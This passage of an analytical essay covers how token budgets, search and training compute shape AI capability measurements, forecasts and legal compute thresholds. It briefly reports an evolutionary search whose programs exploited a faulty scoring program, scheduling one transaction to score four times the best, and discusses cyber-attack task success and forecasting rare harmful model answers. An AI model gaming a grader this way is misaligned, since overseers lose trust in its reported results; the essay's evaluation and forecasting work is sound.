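At the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so $3,000 would pay for about 300 average runs. At the budgets AISI tested, the logarithmic returns were inconvenient for evaluators, who need many tasks and many repeats, but not much of a barrier to a determined user. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the effect of better models from that of better software around them.

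AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, explains part of the logarithmic pattern. For each of 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and found that tasks that take skilled humans longer needed more tokens. A larger token budget therefore lets models complete additional, longer tasks. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, the simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

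AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. It also estimates that a one-minute task takes roughly thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures grow faster than the exponent allows, since with an exponent of 1.0 an hour-long task would take only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. They are useful for judging the scale of the token budgets, but not for extrapolation.

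The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task, measured by how long it takes a human, that each model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Two forecasters using the same models and tasks could therefore estimate different rates of progress simply because they set different token budgets.

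### Tasks that don't reward longer runs

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. For each benchmark, they compared success at the largest budget evaluators typically use with success at a larger one. They also compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. The table shows the averages for four of the benchmarks.

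| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |

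The gains depend heavily on the starting budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, while the table shows almost no gain from raising budgets that were already large. On the fifth benchmark, HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. According to AISI, extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and an agent giving medical advice has little opportunity to do this.

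Ten short runs did better on average than one long run, but the advantage shrank with newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did better with a single long run, although that comparison used only 12 problems. Short runs also need enough tokens to make progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the token budget across ten runs helped only when the total was above about 23 million tokens.

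Models can also stop searching during a long run. Without feedback, they ended more than 90% of their runs on four of the five benchmarks by repeating essentially the same answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised scores by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right. Part of the 25.2-point gain comes from the verifier, and a user without an answer key wouldn't get that part.

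McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models improved mostly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. Tokens per solved task fell on four of six benchmarks, including a set of cybersecurity tasks, but did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Rising success rates are therefore weak evidence that models need fewer tokens for tasks they could already solve.

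### Counting programs in AI-guided search

Some systems combine repeated sampling with learning from earlier results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop in AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind. A language model modifies some of the better programs found so far, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the next round builds on the highest-scoring ones. Each program the evaluator scores is one query.

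*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied FunSearch, an early system of this kind, to the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points, each written as a list of 0s, 1s and 2s, in which no three points lie on a line. With about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any then known.

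This is a rare case in which we can put an upper limit on the bits. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possible collections at around 3^1,600, or 2^2,536. Shifting every point by the same amount turns one cap set into another of the same size, so at least 6,561 collections qualify. The result is therefore worth at most about 2,500 bits relative to choosing a collection at random, and a million blind guesses would account for 20 of them. Most of the rest must come from what the language model had learned, the partly written program that users supplied, and the feedback from earlier scores. But FunSearch searched through programs, and nobody knows what share of short programs produce such a large cap set, so the score could be far lower relative to choosing a program at random.

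Later papers report using far fewer samples. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report in *ShinkaEvolve* that their method needed only 150 evaluations to beat AlphaEvolve at packing 26 circles into a square, and put earlier methods at thousands. The drop from a million samples to 150 in two years is almost 7,000-fold, but it doesn't isolate the gain in search efficiency, because the problems, language models and starting programs all differed. The improvement over AlphaEvolve was also small, with the circles' radii adding up to 2.63598 compared with 2.63586.

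ShinkaEvolve's instructions also contained a lot of knowledge, including the best known result and suggestions about where to place large and small circles. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found that ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with these hints and in one of three without them. Six runs are too few to measure the effect of the hints, but they show why reports of query counts should include the prompt.

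### Comparisons with simple sampling

Measuring how much the evolutionary loop contributes requires comparing it with plain sampling at the same cost. Gideoni and colleagues say developers of these systems typically don't make this comparison. Lange and colleagues did test a version of ShinkaEvolve that always modified the initial program and ignored everything learned since, and it made the slowest progress. They don't say whether it cost the same to run as the full system. Outsiders can't make an equal-cost comparison for AlphaEvolve because they don't know its budget.

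Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods $20 each on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first samples programs independently and keeps the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and asks for new ones. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have changed some of these results.

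On one of the nine problems, an inequality in which lower is better, restating the problem improved the bound about 20 times as much as searching with the original statement. Every method first improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem themselves so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 on the same budget.

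Simple sampling isn't always enough. On a problem about how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, both simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares methods on programs that share out a mobile network's capacity, with 64 proposals per run and ten runs for each method. All three evolutionary versions kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few draws. The methods may have used different amounts of compute per proposal, however. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat both ShinkaEvolve and an open-source system called OpenEvolve on six of nine problems at matched budgets, but this doesn't show how much these complex systems improve on simpler methods.

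The ranking of methods can also depend on the size of the budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 steps for each method and task. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud data centres, EvoX ranked worst with one run and best with 40. Papers in this field usually report between one and three runs, so the method they report as best could easily be the wrong one.

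The extra runs also exposed a fault in a scoring program. One task was to schedule 100 database transactions as quickly as possible, but the scoring program didn't check that a schedule included all of them. Two of the 40 runs with one method found programs that scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times the previous best. A study with three runs would have had an 85% chance of missing this. Measured in bits, the result would show extraordinary search power, but only at satisfying the scoring program. Larger searches are more likely to find such mistakes, so their scores need more checking.

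### Experiments as the scarce resource

In AI research, an experiment can occupy an expensive chip for hours, so choosing which programs to run matters more than writing many of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models make that choice. They built eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen them. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for every model tested, writes and runs the code. Each run allows 40 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100 chip.

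The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's compute multiplier is the computation the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computation the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

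The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That is a saving of 1.2 bits, the measure used for blind search, but relative to a strong human instead of chance. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. On a scale from a deliberately weak solution to the expert's, the leading models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. The difference may arise partly because steady gains in score exponentially reduce the computation needed to match the expert. Suppose scores rise by 0.1 with each doubling of computation. A model that scores 0.1 higher than the expert at every level of computation then needs half as much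 computation to match the expert, and one that scores 0.3 higher needs an eighth. A multiplier that doubles every three months therefore doesn't mean that discoveries get twice as good in that time.

The multiplier counts only experiments, so a model can generate any number of tokens between them. Bayesian optimization makes the same trade, using more computation to reduce the number of queries. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% and the total cost by 53%, although the data are also consistent with no improvement. Model runs still cost far less than human ones. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an average expert run.

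Each of these tasks gives quick and reliable scores, but real research is often messier. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell to about half their earlier values or less, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. Most followed or combined published methods, some changed one substantially, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the lack of new components may reflect the tasks as much as the models.

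### Mathematics in 2026

The most striking mathematical results of 2026 were published with much less information about effort than the experiments above. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each.

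That is a success rate of about 9.3%. With the model itself as the baseline, a success on a randomly chosen problem from the list is worth 3.4 bits. The score is modest because the baseline includes the model's training. The figure also combines full solutions with partial progress.

We can't infer from the success rate alone what more attempts would have achieved. If every problem had the same 9.3% chance, ten independent prompts for each would succeed on about 62% of them. If the model was certain to succeed on those 372 and had no chance on the rest, ten prompts would still give 9.3%. The true figure is probably in between, and a second round of prompts on the same problems would narrow the range considerably. A single prompt can also start a very long run, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of computation.

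Even with a good success rate, results need a reliable verifier. A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026).

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which someone found with Anthropic's model Fable, shows that an answer can be much harder to find than to check. The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map of this kind can reverse it. The counterexample disproves this in three or more dimensions. A computer can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, so the map cannot be reversed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian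 conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

The number of bits we assign to "highly unlikely" would depend on an arbitrary choice of maps. Suppose the baseline samples maps in three dimensions, with terms up to the fifth degree and whole-number coefficients from −5 to 5. Each map has 168 coefficients, so there are about 2^581 maps. Allowing coefficients from −10 to 10 raises that to about 2^738, without making the problem any harder for someone who can reason about it. To score the counterexample against either set, we would also need to know how many other counterexamples the set contains.

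A score against the model's own baseline would mean more. Someone could give the same model the same problem 1,000 times and count the successes. Three successes would mean a rate of one in 333, or 8.4 bits, and dividing the total cost by three would give the cost per success. Neither figure can be calculated from a single published success, because it leaves out the failed attempts. The model would also need to have finished training before the counterexample appeared, since a later model might remember it.

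## Forecasts that start from compute

A cost per success needs repeated attempts, and nobody can run attempts on a model that doesn't exist yet. Many forecasters therefore start from training compute. They estimate how much a capability requires, then project when a developer will be able to supply it. In a model that Epoch AI published in 2023, the capability arrives in the first year when

I × F × A > T

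I is the money spent on the largest training run, F is the number of operations a dollar buys, and A is the number of operations with a base year's methods that it takes to match one operation with newer methods. Forecasters call the product I × F × A effective compute. T is the requirement, measured in operations with the base year's methods.

For 2023, Epoch AI assumed spending of $61 million and 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, or about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If spending rises tenfold and each dollar buys twice as many operations, the developer performs 20 times as many operations. If better methods also make each operation as effective as five were before, effective compute rises 100-fold.

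T is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on how efficiently training searches for a capable model.

### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated T for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her highest estimate, the evolution anchor, is the computation our ancestors' nervous systems have performed since neurons first appeared. She assumed an average of about 10^21 animals alive at a time, each performing about 10^4 operations per second, roughly as many as a nematode worm. Over about a billion years, that comes to around 10^41 operations.

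Natural selection found human intelligence with that much computation, so a developer whose search is at least as efficient should need no more. There is some reason to expect training to be more efficient, because it can use gradients, while selection can gain only a limited number of bits per generation.

The ceiling could be too low. It counts only the computation inside nervous systems, but a developer who wanted to repeat the process would also have to simulate the environment, which nature supplied. The figure also comes from a single success. If only one planet in 1,000 with simple animals ever produces intelligence, the expected compute per success is 1,000 times higher, and we would still find ourselves on the planet where it worked.

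No developer has come near 10^41 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26. Even if methods had improved sixfold a year since 2020, a run of 10^26 would equal only about 5 × 10^30 of the operations Cotra was counting. The anchor still supports the claim that transformative AI is possible, but it is too high to help forecast a dangerous capability in the next few years.

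### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach derives T from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and training data. Its central version is

L = E + 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token of text on average. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable.

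The excess, L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to tell the model's writing from a human expert's. The smaller the excess, the more the judge has to read before deciding. Epoch AI reasoned that if the judge can't reliably tell the two apart after reading text as long as a scientific paper, the model can probably do the scientific work.

The central values give a rough figure:

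1. A human judge should need about 21,000 tokens, the middle of a range from 2,000 to 222,000.
2. Humans are slower than an ideal judge, by a factor that Epoch AI put at about 53. The ideal judge would therefore need about 400 tokens.
3. If "reliably" means odds of nine to one, the excess can be at most 0.0055 nats per token.
4. The cheapest way to reach that excess is a model with about 10^15 parameters trained on about 2 × 10^18 tokens, which takes around 10^34 operations.

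Epoch AI treated such results as a soft upper bound, since there may be ways to automate reasoning that need less compute than imitating human text. It therefore reduced their distance from 10^25 operations, measured in powers of ten, to five-sevenths of what it was. This lowers the example to about 3 × 10^31. Epoch AI also adjusted for the fact that runs of about 10^25 operations had not produced transformative AI.

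The finished model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median date of 2029 and 10% and 90% dates of 2025 and 2084. Epoch AI called the model's inputs "highly speculative", and the calculation is extremely sensitive to some of them. For example, the human slowdown factor came from an internal poll, with a central range from about 10 to 290. Moving across that range changes the 10^34 figure by a factor of more than a billion, because a small change in the permitted error requires an enormous change in compute.

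The median date is still in the future, but the link between imitation and scientific work has weakened. Models produced hundreds of mathematics manuscripts with new results in 2026. If methods have improved sixfold a year since 2023, a run of 10^26 operations is equivalent to about 2 × 10^28 operations with 2023 methods, less than a thousandth of what the example requires. Developers haven't published the compute behind those manuscripts, so the comparison is loose. But reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that work, whether or not they read like a human expert's, so a model may become a useful researcher long before it can imitate an expert perfectly.

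### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, a level that took 6 × 10^25 operations to reach last year takes 10^25 this year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this rate from 1,324 benchmark scores. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they first fitted a statistical model that places 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

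C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

They used three families of Meta's Llama models to separate k from b, because the models in each family share the same methods and differ in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Since 0.297/0.168 is 1.77 and e^1.77 is 5.9, the central estimate is about sixfold a year.

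The three families contain only 12 models in total, and the estimates from them differ widely. Llama 2 implies a fourfold gain per year and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold gain, and the full range is from no gain to 50-fold. A low k means extra compute did little, so the calculation attributes more of the observed progress to better methods.

Errors in the compute figures also matter. Kaplan said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate a new model's compute threefold but estimate the older model's correctly, they will measure a sixfold gain per unit of compute when the true gain is 18-fold.

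### Catching up with an existing capability

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives a much higher estimate. It looks at models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implies a 16-fold gain per year, and a weighted average of the lines implies about 60-fold.

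Because each line has so few models, results can be erratic. Epoch AI notes that this method occasionally gives figures as high as 30,000-fold a year.

Catching up should still be faster than advancing the frontier. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its output, a technique called distillation. In an early example described by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Followers also know that the goal is reachable and often know roughly how the leader got there. The 16- to 60-fold range is therefore much more relevant to how quickly a dangerous capability spreads than to when it first appears.

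### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues challenged this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

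A developer who switched to transformers at the smaller scale and later moved to the larger one would therefore record a further fourfold gain without improving the algorithm. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the total gain since the LSTM exceeds 20,000-fold, an average of 2.23-fold a year over the whole period. Most of the total gain comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data.

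That extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, and the experiments left out better data and post-training. Epoch AI's essay suggests that better data may account for much of the progress. It gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

A blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses training costs to check the rate of progress. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, an open-source project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 for better data, algorithms and engineering, or about 1.9-fold a year. The split is a guess, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this may be weak evidence about gains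 at the frontier.

The size of the distortion also depends on how often a developer measures progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 operations, so the gain looks about threefold. If the company instead tests its new methods at the 2025 scale, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. The correction is small because compute grew only threefold between the two models, but it could be very large over a decade of growth.

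### How the choice moves a date

Suppose a dangerous capability would take 10^28 training operations with the methods of December 2026, and a developer has enough compute for 10^26. The developer needs a 100-fold increase in effective compute. If the number of operations it can run grows g-fold a year and the efficiency of its methods grows a-fold, the increase takes ln 100 / ln(g × a) years.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years if the budget triples annually | Years if the budget stays at 10^26 |
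|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted average) | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The date moves from spring 2029 to autumn 2027 with a growing budget, and from late 2032 to early 2028 with a fixed one. The upper rows are suited to forecasting when the leading developer will reach a capability, and the lower rows to forecasting when a smaller group could copy one that another developer already has.

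The 5.7 years in the top row is probably an underestimate. If most of the 2.23-fold gain comes from using the same algorithms at larger scales, a developer whose budget never grows will miss much of it.

### Progress without larger training runs

Kaplan's disclosure is the strongest evidence that methods now matter more than the size of a training run. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that some Claude models that advanced the frontier were trained with under 10^26 operations. In backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, one commenter says Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes post-training. Another points out that the word "most" means the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

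Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which can be true even if training runs are small. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even at Epoch AI's 2023 price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $250 million, or 0.6% of a year's spending at the third-quarter rate. The rest pays for experiments, other training and serving customers. A forecast based only on the final run would miss most of what the company spends to find better methods.

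Training loss has also started falling faster recently. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published results for OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity, another name for the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Within months, a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the rate of decline by a factor of seven. However, the later rate is based on less than a year of models.

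### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, as did an executive order by President Biden that is no longer in force.

Compute has practical advantages as a trigger because developers plan it before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and regulators can compare it across companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for notification and testing, and updating the threshold as technology changes. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls thresholds one of the best options currently available for identifying models that may be high-risk.

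Forecasts that start from compute worked best when developers improved models mainly by making pretraining larger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could then track the resources used to train a model and roughly predict its capabilities. The link between pretraining compute and capability has since weakened. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, whose added reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, partly because o1 also uses more compute when it answers.

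Totals can also leave out relevant compute. A distilled model may fall well under a threshold because the count excludes its teacher's compute. A training threshold also doesn't cover inference compute, though a user can make the same model much more successful at finding software flaws by running a long search.

Efficiency gains also make any fixed compute threshold outdated. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. The same drop would take ten months at 16-fold a year and nearly three years at 2.23-fold. A law meant to cover every model with a given dangerous capability would therefore need a threshold that keeps falling, and would soon cover many small developers.

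Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 training FLOPs for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

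At six- to 16-fold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold would help for only about a year, so it makes sense only as a temporary fix. The stronger reason to keep thresholds is that regulators can use them to decide where to look before a model exists, which they can't do with capability tests. A model that does badly on those tests should not be exempt because it falls below a threshold. Regulators could also count a developer's total compute, one of the organisation-level approaches that Epoch AI's argument points towards. A company that spends $40 billion a year on compute would then be covered even if all its models stayed under 10^26.

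### If compute growth slows

Forecasts that extend past trends assume that the growth in compute will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time, if it didn't. Their model has two parts:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

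growth of algorithmic efficiency = r × growth of experimental compute

Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm, and γ and r are constants. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows at γ(1 + r) times that rate. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

The result follows from the second equation, which makes experimental compute the only input that limits the discovery of better methods, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold. If the growth rate of compute halves and algorithmic efficiency keeps growing as before, the time horizon still grows at 74% of its former rate. Under the model's assumption, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency halves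 too, and the time horizon grows at only 50% of its former rate.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 without the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would come after the slowdown begins.

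They also used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to check whether the link between compute and the time horizon stays constant. A single slope fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, though the trend flattened somewhat at the top. This supports the first equation but doesn't test the second.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence against the second. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind each original paper. About half would have needed no more than eight H100 chips, and nine needed almost no operations. But he counted only published experiments, leaving out failures and most of the later tests at larger scales. The compute researchers used for innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year.

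Kaplan's figures are also inconclusive. Capabilities grew quickly without much larger training runs, but Anthropic's total compute grew about fourfold a year, and experiments are a source of progress in the model.

The assumption looks most doubtful if AI can do the researchers' work. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026) and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments.

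Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so with compute fixed, ten times as much research labour would speed up progress 3.5-fold. Whitfill and colleagues assume this can't happen, and they say their forecast applies only until AI research labour can drive progress without more compute. The slowdown hasn't begun, since compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to You's figures.

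## Forecasts that start from measured success

Forecasts based on training compute have to guess how much compute a capability requires. Once a model can do a task, even rarely and at great expense, a forecaster can measure the cost per success and estimate when other people will be able to afford it. Suppose a success costs C today, including the failed attempts, and the cost falls g-fold a year. After t years a success costs C/g^t. An actor who can spend B can therefore afford one after

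t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years

The table uses a cost of $1,000,000 and an actor with $10,000.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years until $10,000 is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 100-fold | 1.0 |

The crossing date is less sensitive to the cost, C, than to the rate at which costs fall, g. If the true cost is twice the estimate, the crossing comes 7.6 months later when costs fall threefold a year, and 3.6 months later when they fall tenfold.

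A budget equal to the cost per success buys one success on average. If each attempt is cheap and rarely works, that budget gives only a 63% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes three times the budget, which makes the forecast date a year later if the cost per success falls threefold a year, or about six months later if it falls tenfold.

Estimates of g vary enormously. DeepSeek V4-Pro's 45-fold saving over Claude Opus 4.5 came five months after that model's release, a pace that would cut prices 9,000-fold in a year. In the same AISI tests, GLM-5.2, another model that anyone can download, cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. That 2.5-fold saving would become 15-fold over a year. Both figures depend on what sellers choose to charge. Epoch AI's rough estimate of a five- to tenfold fall each year rests on more evidence, and would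 put the crossing in the example two to three years away.

C is also uncertain when there are few attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for its true success rate and an about tenfold range for its cost per success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten. If the cost per run was the same, the measured cost per success halved without a new model release, though a difference of three runs could be chance.

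### How long to let each run continue

The cost per success also depends on the limit at which the searcher gives up on a run. If the limit is very low, almost every run ends before it can succeed, so each success is expensive. Raising the limit lets more runs finish and lowers the cost per success. As the limit rises further, most of the runs still going have made a fatal mistake or met a problem the model can't solve, so continuing them raises the cost again. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell and then rose in this way on their difficult tasks.

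The turning point comes when an additional success takes as many tokens as the average success so far. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with a limit of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with a limit of 50 million. The higher limit is past the turning point. At the lower limit, one success takes 20 runs on average, which use 40 million tokens. At the higher limit, failed runs alone use 117 million tokens per success. The longer runs succeed six times as often but use about three times as many tokens per success.

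That comparison assumes that short runs keep succeeding 5% of the time when repeated. If they succeed only on a few easy tasks, repeating them won't solve the others. A forecaster should therefore find the lowest cost per success for a single task or a group of very similar tasks. An evaluator who tests only one limit on run length will probably overestimate that cost and predict a date that is too late.

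### When every attempt has failed

If no attempt has succeeded, we can't measure how many attempts a success takes, but the failures still put an upper limit on the success rate. If the success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. For 100 attempts, this chance is 5% when p is 2.95%. So after 100 failures and no successes, the success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after n failures is about 3/n.

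Suppose testers make 100 attempts at $100 each and none succeeds. The true cost per success could still be as low as $3,400. If it is, an actor who spends another $10,000 on the same model has a 95% chance of success. A test with no successes is therefore weak evidence that an actor who can spend as much as the testers did would fail. To be 95% confident that an actor has less than a 5% chance of success, testers need to make about 58 times as many attempts as the actor will, with no successes.

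The limit applies only to the same model, task and settings, so it can't be used to forecast the next model. Repeated attempts that share the same mistakes also provide less evidence than independent ones. On long tasks, a modest improvement in per-step accuracy can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 32-step task 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72% of the time. Counting completed steps, as AISI does on The Last Ones, can therefore reveal progress well before a model first completes the whole task.

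### Extrapolating from the most likely failures

Another approach measures probabilities too small to produce successes in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict whether a model that behaves safely on a few hundred test prompts would give a harmful answer to any of many thousands of prompts. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. For a specific answer, the model's token probabilities give this figure directly, even when it is one in a billion.

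Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
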